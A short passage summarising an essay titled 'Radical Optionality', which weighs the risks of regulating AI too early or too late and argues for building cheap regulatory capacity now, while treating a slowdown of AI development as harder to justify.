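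Governments can make irreversible mistakes too. *Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI regulation, warns that acting too early could lock in badly designed rules, while acting too late could mean missing the chance to govern AI. It recommends building regulatory capacity now, whether one is optimistic or pessimistic about AI. If that capacity is cheap, it may be worth having under almost any estimate of the risk. Slowing AI development is harder to justify this way, because it would be expensive even if the danger turned out to be negligible.
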